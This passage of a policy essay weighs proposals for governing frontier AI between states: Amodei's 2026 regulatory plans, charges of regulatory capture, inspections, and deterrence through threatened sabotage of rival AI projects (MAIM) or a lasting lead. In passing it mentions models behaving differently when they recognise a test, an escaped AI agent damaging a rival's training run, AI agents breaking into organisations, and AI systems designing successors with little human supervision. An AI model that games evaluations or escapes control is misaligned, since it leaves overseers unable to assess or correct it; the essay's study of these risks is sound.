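2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

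The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call within a day, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had already disagreed, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

In November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and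 postponed training its next model from November to January.

The three proposals would put different people in charge, and none makes the balance between states its main subject:

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Are relations between states part of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | An international effort with US support | Partly; the subject is the pace of automated AI research |
| September plan | Evaluators and companies first, then governments | Yes, in the third step, mainly for the sake of safety |
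| November law | The US government and testers it licenses | Only indirectly |

The November plan could still help relations with China. If an American president promised Beijing today that no US company would train a certain kind of model, the president would have to rely on the companies' goodwill or on improvised powers to keep that promise. According to Parekh, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, and other governments would more readily believe a promise backed by one.

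But the rest of Amodei's plan could widen the gap that frightens Beijing. To stop China from catching up while American companies slow down, he would tighten export controls, block Chinese access to foreign data centres and crack down on distillation. If this worked, China might slow down more than the United States. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and protect their advantage in computing power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, a question that an evaluator inside an American laboratory can't answer.

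### The charge of regulatory capture

Americans have mostly argued about who would profit. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

The charge has some basis, because a limit on how fast the whole industry advances would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Anthropic is in the lead. But the plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's training, and the rules would apply only to frontier companies. Congress could address much of the objection by letting public agencies, rather than the companies, choose the evaluators.

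Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei from the opposite direction. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the winning company should decide the pace. This doubt is a reason for public control, so it supports the legal part of the November plan more than the title suggests.

Sacks thinks companies that want to slow down should do so without asking for anything in return. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and he would rather discipline companies through product liability than through an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability may well make companies more careful about ordinary harms. But a government worried about its submarines is not going to sue, and liability works through courts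 after the damage is done.

The law's chances are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto whatever they pass.

### Secrecy, private ownership, speed and sovereignty

Inspectors could be spies, and companies worry about this as much as governments do. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. The best way to reduce this risk is to limit what inspectors see. They could examine a few random racks of chips for signs of tampering without looking at the software. This works for a limit on computing power, but a promise about military uses is much harder to check without looking at the work itself.

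Private ownership is less of an obstacle to inspection than it may seem. Chemical companies already undergo international inspections, and banks have supervisors working in their offices. A government can require similar openness from companies that want access to large numbers of chips. That requires a law, so domestic regulation would have to come before most of the international designs.

The objection that diplomacy is too slow is more serious. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to settle its standard inspection agreement, and AI may change radically in two. Ho and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of leading states and expert bodies that can act quickly. Another reply is to slow the technology. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly help safety research. Negotiators could use that time too, but only if the American and Chinese governments had already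 assigned people to negotiate.

Governments also dislike giving outsiders a say over their most important technology. Chips could be designed to share that power. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it, which would in effect give each party a veto and prevent any single government from controlling the rest. Such a system might suit a group of allies. Between rivals, it would let China and the United States stop each other's training runs, and an administration that rejects even UN oversight of AI is very unlikely to accept that.

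## Could deterrence keep the peace without a new institution?

Deterrence might slow a race for dominance in AI, but governments would still have to do much of what people want a new institution to do. They would have to decide which AI projects they could not tolerate, watch for them and make their intentions clear to rivals. The idea that a lasting American lead would keep the peace has much the same problem.

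### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a rival were building a superintelligence that could dominate a major power, that power would sabotage the project before it was finished. Because every large AI project is vulnerable to sabotage, each state would have a reason not to bid for dominance.

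"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A threatened state would start with espionage and then covertly sabotage the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres or their power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. These steps would give the rival several chances to back down.

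MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival can do any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They see it as a way to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can verify each other's behaviour. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the US research organisation RAND, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side gaining from a first strike. MAIM would make striking first the accepted policy, though against data centres rather than missiles.

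MAIM is partly a prediction about what states will do anyway. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a rough probability for each:

- China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
- If so, it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

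Multiplying these figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The result would be 39% if each figure were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower. The probabilities also depend on one another, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

Even if states do behave this way, peace would be hard to keep. Rivals would have to detect a dangerous project, recognise when it had gone too far, sabotage it reliably and keep any fighting limited.

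### Seeing the project

Frontier data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja think most laboratories guard their secrets badly, but hardware only partly shows what a laboratory can do. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025, in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had watched Chinese AI for years. The model's developers credited better algorithms, among other things. An analyst who counted chips could also raise a false alarm by taking a stockpile meant for a national cloud service as a sign of a rush to build superintelligence.

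Better algorithms make this harder every year, because they reduce the hardware a dangerous project needs. *Against racing to AGI* therefore expects any deterrence regime to be temporary. A secret project could also start from a capable model that anyone can download, which would spare it a huge training run of its own.

Even a spy who stole a laboratory's private test scores could underestimate its model because, as Rendall and colleagues note, models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

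### Recognising the danger point

Hendrycks has proposed a red line that would bar rivals from having thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. He and Khoja say that, by most projections, such a project would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to stop it.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a California institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that this line comes too late and that a state could approach it in small steps. A company might automate a third of its research one year and half the next, without any single step seeming to justify an attack. Something like this may have begun. Rendall and colleagues think AI companies' reliance on coding agents is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself, but it would be hard to name a week in 2026 when a rival should have acted.

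Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. This is a fair point, but an attacker knows when it is about to black out a country, while a laboratory that automates a little more research each month could cross Beijing's limit without knowing where that limit was.

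MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but they can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the amount of computing power in one place. Rivals could monitor that more easily, but they would have to give up a lot of harmless and useful AI.

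### Stopping the project

Sabotage might only delay a determined state. MIRI points out that developers save copies of a model during training and can return to a copy from before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

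The threat of delay may be too weak to deter a state. Suppose a superintelligence project costs 10 and would be worth 100 to the state that completed it. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the state's expected gain is 100 × (1 − *s*) − 10, so it will go ahead unless *s* is at least 0.9. If its rival also promised to punish it with a loss of 50, whether or not the sabotage worked, *s* would need to be only 0.4. A state with unreliable sabotage is therefore under pressure to threaten such punishment too, which MIRI considers more likely to get out of control.

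Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think today's AI is easy to disrupt because it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware and a fragile supply chain. A rival could probably cause serious delay, but this would help only if the two governments used the time to reach an agreement.

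*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that for deterrence to work, laboratories would have to keep out criminals and terrorists while remaining open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. American policy is moving towards tighter security, since Trump's June memorandum offers companies help in protecting their models. After AI agents broke into several organisations in 2026, it would be hard to persuade any company to leave a gap in its defences for Chinese intelligence.

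### Keeping the response limited

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the threat of retaliation can deter sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the chance of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response. Data centres also serve the wider economy, so an attack on an AI project could look like an attack on the country. MAIM's proposers want new data centres built in remote areas, which would save lives in an attack but wouldn't settle how a president would respond.

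Both governments would also have to know the rules. *Against racing to AGI* warns that the system works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who doesn't know about it. An official who had never heard of MAIM would see the sabotage of a private company as an unprovoked attack. There is little sign that Beijing thinks in these terms. Mazarr says most reports find that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and don't see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*, reports that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI seriously threatened Chinese infrastructure, but this is a fear of hacking rather than of conquest.

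If both sides did believe in MAIM, they might become too ready to act. Each could expect to be attacked once its rival thought it was close to success, and decide to attack first. Mazarr and two colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would be worse without agreed steps and regular talks. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack under any doctrine. But a declared policy of sabotage would give both militaries a reason to enter each other's networks in advance, and neither could be sure that the other's intrusion was only preparation.

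Hendrycks and Khoja also say that deterrence doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack. That may be true of the decision to start a dangerous project, but much less so once something has gone wrong. If an escaped American AI agent damaged a Chinese laboratory's training run, Beijing might think that Washington had begun to escalate, and escalate further in response.

### Resilience and shared control

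Some RAND researchers want deterrence to rest on the ability to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain less by attacking it. Mazarr similarly wants the United States to disperse and protect its data centres, while it and its rival formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.

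Relying on protection is closer to the Cold War arrangement, but it conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja would take heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation that a state wanted to dominate, while Mazarr would take protection as a reason for everyone to worry less. Because the protection looks the same in either case, the two governments would have to tell each other which theory they were following.

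Other variants keep the threat but have states share the means of carrying it out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could jointly control off-switches for destabilising projects, which would be safer than attacking them with missiles. A more ambitious version would put most frontier computing power in a few secure sites under an international organisation, and let both the organisation and each member state halt dangerous work there. If one government took control of the organisation, the others could still halt the work.

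But a wrongful halt becomes more likely as more parties hold a switch. If five holders each had a 2% chance per year of halting work wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful halt would be about 10% a year. With fifteen holders, it would be 26%. The members would also need rules for restarting work and someone to settle disputes, so this version of deterrence requires a new institution.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a much more modest step, a public agreement to punish any state that breaks its promises, with a penalty larger than what the state gained by breaking them. The agreement would also include a request to any future superintelligence about how to treat the people who had cheated to build it. This would need no staff or inspectors, but a state that had gained a decisive advantage might be too powerful to punish,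 and a future AI might ignore the request.

### Peace through one side's lead

The other proposal that needs no new institution is for one country or alliance to get ahead in AI and stay there. Its supporters argue that nobody would start a war if everyone knew the United States would win it. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Aschenbrenner gives the fullest argument for this view. Amodei also wants democracies to lead, though he asks them to slow down.

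NIPP, a US defence think tank, also argues against limits. It says AI is a general-purpose capability that countries compete over much as industries do, so inspectors can't count and cap it like missiles. It also says China is behind in foundation models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Wildeford and Delaney describe how a leader in AI might protect its position by promising massive retaliation for sabotage, strengthening its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreement on red lines.

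A secure lead could well prevent a major war, because the weaker side would have little hope of winning. But geopolitical stability also requires that no major state expects to gain by coercion, and a dominant state might expect to. The period before the lead is secure is even more dangerous, because rivals have a reason to launch a preventive attack.

Critics also doubt that the lead would last or go to the right country. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win, and that it might not be the United States. Mazarr expects AI to advance unevenly across fields, so no country would be ahead in everything. If he is right, both the danger of sudden domination and the chance that a lead would end the contest are exaggerated. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the leading country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with little human supervision,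 because a loss of control would threaten the allies too.

### Could a leader reassure its rivals?

A government leading in AI that wanted to avoid a preventive attack would have to convince others that it would not threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why making a large sacrifice may not convince them. Suppose avoiding war is worth 5 units to a peaceful government and 25 to an aggressive one, which also hopes to dominate everyone later. Both would give up 4 units to calm their rivals, but only the aggressive government would give up 6, so neither sacrifice would show that a government is peaceful.

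A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle. The leader could place assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked. In the example, the loss would have to exceed 20 to deter an aggressive government, and superintelligence might make that government so rich that it didn't care. A new president might also have different aims from the one who made the promise.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are uncertain. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40% chance that Washington would use it to destroy China's independence. Beijing would put the overall danger at 10%. Reassurance that cut the 40% to 20% would halve the danger, which might be enough to prevent an attack. Regular diplomacy would help by giving Beijing new evidence whenever American leaders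 or their aims changed.

They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. In the United States, companies write these documents, but foreign governments may read them as national policy. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

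### Who would maintain the deterrent?

Both approaches leave several continuing tasks:

| Task | Why threats of sabotage need it | Why a lasting lead needs it | Who could do it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define red lines | A rival must know which projects would provoke an attack | A rival must know that sabotage would bring retaliation | Trump and Xi, through their security advisers |
| Watch laboratories | To find a bid for dominance | To know whether the lead is real | Intelligence agencies |
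| Explain accidents | So that a runaway agent doesn't look like sabotage | So that it doesn't look like the leader's first attack | The US-China incident channel, once someone runs it |
| Reassure rivals | So that a state that stops doesn't expect others to overtake it | So that others don't attack before the lead is secure | Diplomats, with help from AI companies |

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss red lines, agree on steps of escalation and eventually inspect data centres with the help of AI. None of this requires a new organisation at the start. They expect deterrence to push states towards such cooperation, so their main disagreement with people who want an agency is over what should come first. The nuclear powers likewise needed hotlines and regular meetings to manage their threats.

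The published agenda of the US-China AI dialogue doesn't include red lines, although the dialogue is the obvious place to discuss them. The people who lead the dialogue also don't command the forces that would carry out sabotage. Those forces could prepare to attack a data centre without knowing whether anyone had told the other government what would provoke an attack.
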